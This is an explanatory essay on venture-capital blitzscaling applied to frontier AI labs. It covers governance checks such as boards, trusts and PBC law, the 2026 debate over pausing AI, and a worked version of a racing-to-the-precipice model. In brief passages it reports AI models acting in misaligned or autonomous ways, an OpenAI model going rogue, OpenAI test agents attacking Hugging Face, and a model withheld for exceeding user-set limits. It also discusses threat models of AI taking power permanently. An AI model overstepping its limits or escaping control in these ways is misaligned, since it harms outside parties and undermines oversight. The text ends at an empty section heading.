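# Safeguards on rapid AI scaling, and who should have the power to impose them

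## What is the Silicon Valley model of growth, and what would a safeguard on it be?

The Silicon Valley model of growth is a way of building companies with venture capital, which is money that specialised funds put into young firms in exchange for shares. The firm spends the money on expanding faster than its rivals, often at a loss, and leaves many problems for later. Its founders usually stay in control. Amazon and Facebook grew this way. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, use much of the same method in artificial intelligence.

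Both companies build frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. They do so by scaling, which means spending more on computing power, data, staff and data centres to make the models more capable and more widely used. A safeguard, or check, on scaling is a rule, right or body that can delay, limit or stop that expansion. (Engineers also use the word for technical safeguards inside a model, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons.) Founders, investors, lawyers and governments disagree about whether anyone should have this power over AI companies and, if so, who.

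### Why venture funds want a few enormous winners

A venture fund raises money from large institutions, buys stakes in a number of startups, and gets money back when a startup sells itself to a bigger company or lists on a stock exchange. *In praise of failure*, by Evans, gives figures from Horsley Bridge, an institution that invests in many such funds, on just over 7,000 investments made between 1985 and 2014. About half returned less than the fund had put in. Six per cent returned at least ten times the stake and produced 60 per cent of all returns. The best funds had more losing deals than the others, but their winners were much bigger.

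Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 startups. Ten fail completely, nine return only their $10 million, and one returns 60 times the investment, so the fund turns $200 million into $690 million. Rescuing five of the failures so that they returned their money would have added $50 million, while raising the winner's return from 60 times to 80 would have added $200 million. A fund manager who has done this sum will want every company in the portfolio to try for an enormous outcome, including companies that would do quite well growing more slowly.

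Founders cannot spread the risk like this, because they have one company and often most of their savings in it. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) describes an unwritten bargain that makes up for this. The founder agrees to the high-risk strategy, and in return the investors let the founder sell some shares early, keep the job when the company struggles and have a soft landing if it fails. Staff, customers and the public also carry some of the risk, but they have no part in the bargain and are not compensated. Broughman and Wansley could not observe private meetings, so their theory rests on good circumstantial evidence, namely what venture capitalists recommend in public and similarities in how startups behave.

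### Blitzscaling

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture firm Greylock, gave the method its best-known name. His claim, in the 2018 talk behind the Computer History Museum's *Blitzscaling*, was that Silicon Valley had learned that growing fast matters more than being first. Hoffman and Yeh (2019), in *The Blitzscaling Basics*, define blitzscaling as putting speed ahead of efficiency while the outcome is still uncertain, and set it beside three tamer kinds of growth:

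| | Outcome still uncertain | Outcome well understood |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency first | Classic startup growth | Classic scaleup growth |
| Speed first | Blitzscaling | Fastscaling |

A fastscaling company wastes money to grow when its bankers can model the return, while a blitzscaling company does so before anyone can. Hoffman and Yeh think blitzscaling is rational when the potential reward is large and rivals are close behind, because a company that looks like the leader attracts the best staff and the most capital, which help it grow further. They consider the waste minor compared with the harm of coming second. Their main example is Amazon, which grew from 151 employees and $5.1 million in revenue in 1996 to 7,600 employees and $1.64 billion in 1999.

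Hoffman and Yeh acknowledge dangers to the company itself. They compare uncontrolled growth to cancer and recall that Oracle, the database company, nearly went bankrupt after chasing sales while its technology and finances lagged behind. Broughman and Wansley draw attention to the book's harsher advice to "let fires burn", meaning that founders should neglect any long-term risk that does not threaten the company's survival soon. PayPal, where Hoffman was an executive, put off dealing with illegal transactions, reasoning that it was still too small for them to matter much. Zenefits, an insurance startup, knowingly let unlicensed salespeople act as brokers until regulators in Washington state, where that is a felony, opened an investigation.

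The same book accepts a need for tighter risk management in synthetic biology. So even the best-known advocates of blitzscaling do not recommend it equally for everything, and much of the argument about AI depends on whether a frontier model is more like a payments website or an engineered organism.

### How founders keep the votes

Moving this fast requires someone who can make decisions without asking for approval. Shareholders normally get one vote per share to elect the board of directors, which oversees the company, hires and fires its chief executive, and approves its largest decisions. Investors who dislike a gamble can vote in different directors. Founders avoid this by creating classes of shares with different numbers of votes. If they own 10 of a company's 100 shares, and each of theirs carries ten votes while the rest carry one, they have 100 of the 190 votes with a tenth of the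 ownership.

Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, compared with 18 of 261 in 2000 (Ritter, *Initial Public Offerings*, 2026). The recent wave of dual-class firms consists mostly of founder-led technology companies with venture backing (Adams and Ferreira, *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, 2026). One explanation is that when capital is plentiful, investors compete for founders, who can then insist on control (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs*, 2021). Anthropic's seven co-founders, for example, jointly hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the ordinary votes, though a separate trust elects most of the board.

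Unequal voting rights have not obviously hurt shareholders. In Ritter's figures for listings from 1980 to 2024, technology companies with unequal votes beat the market by about 14 percentage points over three years, while those with one class of share trailed it by about 15. That may only be because the strongest companies get the terms they want, and Adams and Ferreira judge the research on the value of such shares inconclusive. Share prices are also a poor guide to risks to people who own no shares.

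### Why the method suits AI

The main ingredient of a frontier model is computing power, which companies can buy. To train a model, a company runs many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months while a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts its data well. The prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve as developers increase computing power, data and model size together, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Nobody can tell from the curve which skills a model will gain, but larger training runs have generally produced models that can do more of what customers will pay for. Investors respond to the revenue by supplying more capital, which the company spends on more computing power to train the next model.

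Anthropic is an example of how fast this growth can be. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.24 billion, according to the company's amended filing, reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That November, investors bought $81.3 billion of its shares in a record initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). By then the company had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That total covers answering customers' requests as well as training, so it is not the cost of any one model. Higher revenue has not always brought higher profit.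 Revenue rose 47 per cent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, but an operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million.

A shorter feedback loop has begun to form inside Anthropic, where staff use each model to help build the next one. In September 2026 Claude models wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, as the core of the business plan, and understands the company to be telling investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. That reasoning is almost the same as the reasoning behind blitzscaling, though this is one commentator's reading of a long legal document.

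Some mistakes in scaling AI are harder to correct than those made under the older pattern of growth, which matters for safeguards. Hoffman and Yeh attributed much of the success of fast growth to the flexibility of software, which lets a company correct its mistakes in days or weeks. A company cannot so easily change a half-built data centre or a long-term contract for chips.

### What a safeguard could act on

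The word "pause" doesn't specify what would stop. An AI company decides separately whether to train a model, whether to use it internally, whether to release it, and how much money to commit to the chips and data centres it needs.

Stopping a training run prevents a capability from being developed, at least at that company. But evidence is most limited at this stage, because testers can examine only unfinished versions. Once a model exists, staff can use it to write code and run experiments on the company's own systems long before any customer sees it. A rule that applies only at release would not cover this internal use. That gap matters because models can already act in unintended ways. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus, as quoted by Mint, that its models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways".

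By the time of release, the company has its best evidence about the model and a finished product it badly wants to sell. Release can range from a few selected customers to everyone. It is hardest to undo when the company publishes the model's files, because anyone can then keep a copy.

Committing money to chips and data centres affects a company's later decisions, even though it causes no direct harm through the model. Anthropic has $69.8 billion of commitments due within twelve months, and a company that owes that much has a strong reason to keep selling.

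A promise may cover only some of these decisions. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems", in a statement carried by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (2026). Pacing means deliberately slowing development without ending it. The promise clearly covers training and release, but it is unclear whether "deployment" includes use inside the company. The promise does not cover spending, and it leaves the judgement to the company.

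### How a safeguard could act

Safeguards differ in force as well as in their object, and many real arrangements combine several of these powers:

- Somebody may have a right to information before the company acts. Anthropic's trustees, for instance, receive advance notice of certain key board actions, as its outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explain. Notice stops nothing unless whoever receives it can do something more.
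- A decision may have to wait, for a set number of days or until a test is finished. Delay buys evidence and costs the company some of its lead.
- A body may hold a veto. A committee of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, for example, can halt a model's release.
- An outside body may appoint and remove the directors. This reaches every decision the company takes, but only indirectly and often late, since new directors arrive after the old ones have made the choice in question.
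- A court or regulator may punish the company afterwards, as in the Zenefits case. Fear of punishment can prevent harm in advance, but it weakens once the possible damage far exceeds anything the company could pay.

### One decision, three kinds of company

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the corporation and those it serves. The corporation's legal form determines whom it serves.

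Suppose a company has a new model ready. Releasing it now would earn $2 billion more than waiting six months for better protections. Testers estimate a 1 per cent chance that, without those protections, criminals would use the model to do $500 billion of damage to hospitals and power grids. The company's lawyers think it would then have to pay $20 billion and the victims would bear the rest. For simplicity, this example ignores any benefits to the model's users.

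In an ordinary company the directors work for the corporation and, through it, for the shareholders. They count harm to outsiders when it hurts the company through lawsuits, lost customers or new laws. Here the expected cost to the company is 1 per cent of $20 billion, or $0.2 billion, so release has an expected net gain of $1.8 billion. The directors could still wait. Under the business judgment rule, American courts seldom overrule a board that informed itself, had no personal stake and acted in good faith, and a board might reasonably fear that a disaster would ruin the business. But it would have trouble arguing that it gave up the shareholders' $2 billion purely for the sake of outsiders.

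A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors must serve its stated purpose. If that purpose is to make AI benefit everyone, the directors must count the victims' expected loss in full (1 per cent of $480 billion, or $4.8 billion) and count the $2 billion only for what it would do for the mission. The case for release is then much weaker, though a board could still make one. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) recounts that OpenAI's leaders decided in 2019 that donations could not pay for frontier models. A director who believed this might argue that without the revenue the nonprofit would soon be unable to pursue its mission. If the directors abandon the purpose, the state's attorney general is mainly responsible for taking them to court.

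A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company that falls between the two. Under the Delaware law that Frazier quotes, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its public benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. In the invented case, the directors must weigh the victims' $4.8 billion against the company's $1.8 billion gain, and those numbers give them good grounds to wait. But the law doesn't set how much weight each interest gets. A board that thought the testers' 1 per cent estimate was far too high, or the revenue vital, could release the model and probably defend the choice. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over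 how the directors balance these interests, so the hospitals could not sue on that ground.

Unless the company arranges otherwise, shareholders also choose a PBC's directors, and they can choose people who will strike the balance in favour of release. A mission lock is a legal arrangement that makes it hard for owners or managers to put profit ahead of the stated purpose, for example by letting a body with no financial stake choose the directors. Anthropic's trust and the nonprofit's power over OpenAI are both attempts at a mission lock.

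## Why do some people say AI growth should not be restrained?

Some opponents of restraint reject any deliberate slowing of AI, whoever decides on it. Others accept that a company may hold back its own model, and object only when a government or a group of rivals makes the decision. Most opponents believe that faster technological progress is good for nearly everyone, a view that became prominent in Silicon Valley in 2023.

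### The manifesto and effective accelerationism

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) is the best-known statement of the view that AI growth should not be restrained. Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. He argues that populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited, so technology is the only lasting source of growth, and growth pays for everything else a society wants. He trusts markets to decide which technologies to build. He names as an "enemy" the precautionary principle, the idea that society should restrict a new technology until there is good evidence that it is safe. He also lists "existential risk" and "risk management" among the ideas that he says have demoralised society.

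Andreessen's list of "patron saints" begins with the online account of a pseudonymous writer called Beff Jezos. This writer announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, on Twitter in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Beff's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* argues that life arose because matter tends to rearrange itself in ways that extract energy from its surroundings. A civilisation that uses more energy and builds more intelligence continues this process, so accelerationists want to help it along. But a natural tendency isn't necessarily one people should encourage, since an epidemic also extracts energy and spreads.

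### What opponents said in 2026

The dispute became urgent in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed slowing AI development and promised outside evaluators permanent access to his company. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind agreed with him, as Fortune's *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system* (2026) reports, but four powerful people did not.

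President Trump wrote a week later that his government would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry, and that the existing courts could deal with bad behaviour. He had been less firm in July, when he floated further controls after an OpenAI model went rogue, according to Semafor. RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes a post showing that by November he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence".

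David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, thinks loss of control and mass unemployment are legitimate worries that AI companies have exaggerated. He does not object to a company slowing itself down. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," he told CBS News, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reproduces a post in which he told the labs they could slow down without an exemption from competition law or a government approval scheme.

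Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies buy. In an interview, he put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero and said the industry should go as fast as it can (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). At an earlier event, he had said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. The two statements are hard to reconcile, although Dina was working from an excerpt of the interview.

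Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wants each lab to set its own pace. As an example, he says Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking rivals to do the same. He also supports independent evaluators and says Meta will devote most of its computing power to products for people, not to AI that improves itself. Meta made all of these commitments voluntarily (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).

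### Delay costs lives and income

If AI speeds up medicine, a pause will lead to deaths that could have been prevented. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the victims. Andreessen calls them "a form of murder". Suppose AI will eventually halve the deaths from a disease that kills 600,000 people a year. Delaying that by one year would lead to 300,000 more deaths. Delay also means lost income. In a $30 trillion economy, getting a 1 per cent gain a year late costs $300 billion. Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create. Most of the loss from holding them back would therefore fall on the public.

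These sums assume that a pause in AI development delays the cure by the same length of time, but it might not. Clinical trials take years regardless of what AI labs do, and doctors and scientists could keep using existing models while a company paused work on the next one. In response to the manifesto, Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in medicine, and why Andreessen had not counted the lives that AI might end.

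Nordhaus's figure also describes how sellers and buyers share the gains and leaves out harm to everyone else. A company that bears only a small part of the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent it, just as a company that keeps little of the benefit has too little reason to innovate. The argument does establish that delay means losing benefits, and anyone proposing a safeguard has to weigh that loss against the risk the safeguard reduces.

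### A slower United States would hand the lead to China

An American pause would not bind Chinese companies. The strongest version of this argument is that the world would get the same dangerous models slightly later, from developers who answer to an authoritarian government, and the United States would be less able to defend itself against them. Sacks told CBS that if America paused all development, China would "race ahead". Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 Trump postponed an order that would have set up government testing of advanced models, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead.

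Whether a pause would end the American lead over China depends on the size of that lead. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated early in 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch based this on test scores, which do not capture everything that matters in practical use. Some Chinese models are good enough to matter. The AI Daily Brief reported that an open Chinese model helped Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

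If the American lead is seven months and every American lab stopped for three months while Chinese labs continued at full speed, the lead would shrink to four months. Chinese developers learn partly from American research and from the outputs of American models, so they might progress more slowly without new research and models to study. At half speed they would gain only a month and a half. A year-long American pause would erase the whole lead if Chinese labs continued at full speed, and nearly all of it if they continued at half speed. The argument that restraint would let China catch up is therefore strong against a long pause by the whole American industry, but much weaker against a few weeks of testing before release. It has little force against one American company slowing down while its American rivals continue, which is why Sacks can make it and still tell Anthropic to stop if it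 wants to.

Chinese companies also face restraints. American export controls limit their access to the most advanced chips, and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the chip embargo troubled him more than any shortage of money. Since 2023, the Chinese government has required security assessments for public chatbots and similar services that could influence public opinion, and developers must register their algorithms with the internet regulator. These rules are closer to an approval system than anything in American federal law. But officials designed them mainly to control the content these services give the public, and they exempt companies' internal research and development, so they would probably not stop a Chinese lab from training a dangerous model.

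Many supporters of pacing also want America to stay ahead. Amodei, answering Sacks's criticisms, wrote that Anthropic wanted to maintain the American lead. The disagreement is partly about whether to give up some of that lead for safety. Agreement with Beijing may also be possible, since Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, have jointly acknowledged the need for safety measures, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

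### Rules favour the companies that can afford them

Much of the cost of obeying a rule is the same for large and small companies. If compliance costs $10 million a year, it would take a third of the revenue of a startup that earns $30 million, but about 0.03 per cent of what Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026. Large companies may therefore welcome regulation that keeps competitors out. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

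Sacks has accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for a new industry body that would test models before release, based on the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that he called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Huang makes a similar charge. In an interview quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang wants the AI doom and a gloom to stop*, he asks why people in the industry want governments to "suffocate startups". In PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026), Andreessen claims that officials in the Biden administration told him AI would belong to "two or three big companies" under government control and advised him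 not to fund AI startups. He says that he is partly paraphrasing.

Lawmakers can write rules that spare small companies. Sacks criticized Anthropic for supporting California's Senate Bill 53, which requires more openness from AI developers and protects whistleblowers, according to The Decoder. Amodei replied that Anthropic had backed the bill only after it exempted all but the biggest labs, 404 Media reports. The law's strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, also points out that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

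A financial motive does not show that an argument about AI rules is wrong, and both sides may have one. Anthropic might gain from strict rules, while Nvidia gains when AI companies buy more chips, and venture investors gain when startups grow. A warning about biological weapons can be true even if it benefits the company that gives it.

The argument that restraint protects incumbents is more convincing against agreements among the leading labs. Rivals who agree to slow down together may preserve their positions and weaken competition, whatever their intentions. Subscribers sued several AI companies in September 2026, alleging that coordinated slowdown plans broke antitrust law and would make their subscriptions less valuable. They did not object to the companies asking the federal government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, only to private restraint without public authority.

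### Nobody can foresee the harms well enough

Andreessen bases his argument against restraining AI on the economist Friedrich Hayek's writing on central planning. Knowledge about what people need is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, and a central planner cannot collect it. A regulator who sets limits on AI in advance has a similar problem, because nobody yet knows how people will use the models or what will go wrong. Andreessen also thinks the precautionary principle stopped the spread of civilian nuclear power, and that society has suffered from that mistake ever since.

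Early AI rules show how easily lawmakers can choose the wrong threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Soon after lawmakers agreed on this figure, developers began to improve models by letting them compute for longer while answering a question. The training total does not include this extra computation.

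However, Hayek was writing about what people want to buy, and the people at risk from a dangerous model may not be customers. The best information about such a model is also concentrated in the company that built it rather than spread across the market, so evaluators with access to the company may learn more than customers can. Rules can also be based on test results instead of forecasts. For example, a rule could require a company to add protections once testers find that its model can help an amateur attack a power grid.

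Not knowing what will happen is also a poor reason to be confident that nothing will go wrong. Semafor cites an MIT survey of 272 experts who judged that 18 of 24 categories of AI risk had a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results before 2030. These opinions could be badly wrong, but someone who thinks nobody can foresee the harms has no good reason to prefer Huang's estimate of zero.

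### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach some of the same policy conclusions for different reasons. They do not share Andreessen's enthusiasm for speed and accept that AI can cause serious harm. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades because organisations took a long time to adopt them. They argue that new abilities may appear quickly in the lab, but businesses and governments are slow to hand over important work to AI and can keep control as they do so.

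Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm. Defenders can use AI to find weaknesses in software before attackers do, and public health agencies can prepare for a dangerous pathogen whether or not AI helped to design it. Companies can report incidents so that others learn from them. Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of restricting who may develop powerful models because they expect such restrictions to be hard to enforce and to concentrate the technology in a few companies, where a single failure would affect everyone.

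They later clarified the limits of this view. In a November 2025 essay written with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, they agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed very strong general AI in the near future. Both groups supported transparency, outside auditing and more government expertise. Their main remaining disagreement was over how soon such systems would arrive.

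The Hugging Face attack provides evidence for and against the original essay. Hugging Face used AI to defend itself, which is an example of resilience. But CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the attack came from models OpenAI was still testing, and slow adoption by businesses doesn't protect anyone from harm that begins inside a lab.

### Markets, liability and reputation already discipline companies

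Customers will not trust an AI agent that ignores their instructions, so companies have a commercial reason to make their models reliable. Zuckerberg expects trust to become one of the main ways models compete. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants to discipline companies mainly through product liability, not an approval scheme. Under the European Union's new strict liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, a victim must show that a defective product caused the harm but need not prove carelessness. Huang regards safety as an engineering problem and expects market pressure to hold companies accountable, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

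Companies sometimes hold products back. Besides Meta's delay of Muse, OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits users set. The decision served both public safety and OpenAI's commercial interest, since customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

Markets restrain companies less well when the victims are not customers. Hugging Face had not bought the OpenAI models that attacked it, and those models had not reached the market, so no buyer could have punished OpenAI by refusing them. Lawsuits are limited by what a company can pay, and lawyers may struggle to prove which model caused a particular harm. A company may also fear losing its lead more than it fears a lawsuit. Forlini (2026) notes in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that coordinated restraint fails if one participant does not comply,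 and describes Zuckerberg as an accelerationist.

### Whoever controls the brake gains dangerous power

A government that can refuse permission for a new model could also use that power to favour companies that support it, or to demand that a chatbot express certain opinions. Zuckerberg argues on similar grounds for spreading the benefits and control of AI widely instead of leaving them to a few companies, institutions or governments. Amodei's critics, as The AI Daily Brief summarises them, see concentration of power as the real danger, and some accuse Anthropic of giving itself the authority to decide which ideas are dangerous.

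The Trump administration has supplied some evidence for this fear, though it opposes a slowdown. The Defense Department tried to blacklist Anthropic by labelling it a supply-chain risk, which a judge later ruled illegal. The Commerce Department temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's most advanced models. A government can evidently pressure an AI company without any new safety law.

But without safeguards, power over AI stays with the executives and founders who decide what to train and release, and few of the people affected can vote them out. The blacklisting case also shows that courts can limit officials who exceed their authority. Lawmakers can narrow officials' power in advance by requiring published reasons, setting a deadline for each decision and allowing appeals. The argument is a good reason to design a safeguard carefully, and it applies to private bodies as well as governments.

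### Which safeguards each argument would rule out

The table asks how far each argument, if it were correct, would count against three kinds of safeguard.

| Argument | A company's own board or trust | An agreement among companies | Government rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay costs lives and income | Yes, if it slows useful work | Yes | Yes |
| China would take the lead | Hardly, if American rivals continue | Yes, if the slowdown is long | Yes, if the slowdown is long |
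| Rules favour incumbents | No | Yes | Yes, unless small companies are exempt |
| Nobody can foresee the harms | Only against limits fixed in advance | Only against limits fixed in advance | Only against limits fixed in advance |
| Markets and liability are enough | No, though it may seem unnecessary | It seems unnecessary | Against prior approval, but not liability law |
| The brake gives dangerous power | Somewhat, depending on who appoints the body | Yes | Yes |

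Andreessen objects to "any deceleration", which would include a company's own decision to wait. Sacks and Zuckerberg accept such a decision, as Huang did before his most recent remarks. They disagree with Amodei mostly about whether anyone outside the company should have a say. If only the company decides, nobody can stop its leaders beforehand when they wrongly believe they have a risk under control.

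## Why do others say it needs outside or board-level checks?

Supporters of outside or board-level checks argue that an AI company's leaders gain more from speed than the public does and lose less when something goes wrong, so people with different incentives should be able to overrule them, even if they are neither reckless nor dishonest. Supporters also claim that outsiders bear much of the harm, some harm is permanent, the people making the decisions own shares, and a careful company loses ground to careless rivals.

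### Outsiders bear much of the harm

An externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The hospitals in the invented release would bear such a cost, because an accident would do $500 billion of damage and the company would pay only $20 billion.

Suppose that extra testing would cut the chance of the accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. On average, this would save society $2.5 billion but the company only $0.1 billion. If the testing costs $1 billion, a company that counts only its own costs will skip it.

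Opponents of restraint can reply that the public also gets most of the benefit of new technology. That is a good reason to build AI, but a weaker reason to build it quickly. When a company releases a model three months before a rival releases an equally good one, the public gains three months of use, while the company gains customers who would otherwise have gone to the rival and may keep them for years.

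### Some harm is permanent

Lawsuits and fines come after the harm, so they are little use if nobody can repair it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue that humanity could probably survive disasters caused by people misusing AI. They don't think it could recover if AI systems became able to take power from humans permanently. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt to developing such systems. They give reasons for expecting developers to lose control but don't fully defend that claim.

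Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who long expected a fairly gradual and safe transition, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Nobody has observed a loss of control on that scale, so this part of the argument depends on judgement about future systems.

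### The people deciding own shares

Startups usually pay their leaders and senior staff partly in shares. An executive with shares worth $50 million might have to decide on a release that has a 99 per cent chance of raising the share price by 10 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that makes the shares worthless. On average, the executive gains about $4.5 million by going ahead. That average gain is the same whether the disaster would cost outsiders $1 billion or $500 billion, because shares cannot fall below zero.

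Share ownership gives executives a strong reason to avoid accidents that would ruin the company, but directors can have other interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that two new OpenAI directors run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, which may create conflicts of interest. Giving the decision to people with no financial stake is meant to remove these pressures.

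### Careful companies lose ground to careless rivals

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer, because none had solved how to control and monitor its models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him in its account of the debate inside OpenAI, which released its new flagship model that same month. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk, whose SpaceXAI is another lab in the race, has indicated that he competes because others would build superintelligence without him.

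*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to show how a race can push everyone into taking risks. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

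A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, e and µ are both 1, and neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If both choose a safety level of 0.9, each wins half the time and has an expected result of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. A team that cuts its safety to 0.8 wins 59.5 per cent of the time and raises its expected result to 0.476. The other team has the same reason to cut. Both stop at 0.5, because a team that went on to 0.4 would reduce its expected result from 0.25 to 0.238. At a safety level of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both had kept complete safety, each team's expected result would have been 0.5, twice as high.

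The same reasoning works for any number of teams, n. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if µ/(en) is above 1. With five teams instead of two, s falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent, because each team expects to win only a fifth of the time and so its own safety cuts are less likely to cause a disaster.

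Knowing more about the competition makes disaster more likely. The table gives the chance of disaster when e = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

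A team that knows it is weak will take risks, because it would almost certainly lose if it were careful. When everyone's skill is public, the most skilled team always wins, but it has to cut safety until the runner-up can gain nothing by overtaking it. If teams consider a rival's win as bad as a disaster (e = 1), a leader that is ahead by 0.1 can keep a safety level of only 0.1, which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster. Close races are therefore the most dangerous, and AI companies publish test scores that let rivals see how close they are.

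Extra teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill level, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. Lower enmity always reduces it. In the first example, halving enmity (e) to 0.5 removes the danger completely.

Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions can be used to work out what would happen if a board forced one team to be careful, a case they do not consider. In the first example, suppose one team must maintain complete safety. If its rival keeps its safety level at 0.5, the careful team wins only one time in eight, and the chance of disaster falls only from 50 to 44 per cent. If the rival knows about this commitment and adjusts, its best choice is a safety level of about 0.82. The chance of disaster then drops to about 12 per cent, and the careful team wins a third of the time. So a check on one company could make its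 rivals more careful, provided they believe that the company cannot escape it.

This result, like the rest, comes from a very simplified model with one race and one winner, while real companies release many AI systems and learn from accidents. The model has no regulators, no customers who avoid unsafe products and no safety research that also improves a product. Assuming e = 1 is extreme, since most people would much rather lose to a competitor than cause a catastrophe. The model also leaves out the public, whose losses do not affect any team's choice. It explains why well-meaning competitors might take risks that none of them wants, but its percentages are not estimates of real danger.

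### The breach of Hugging Face

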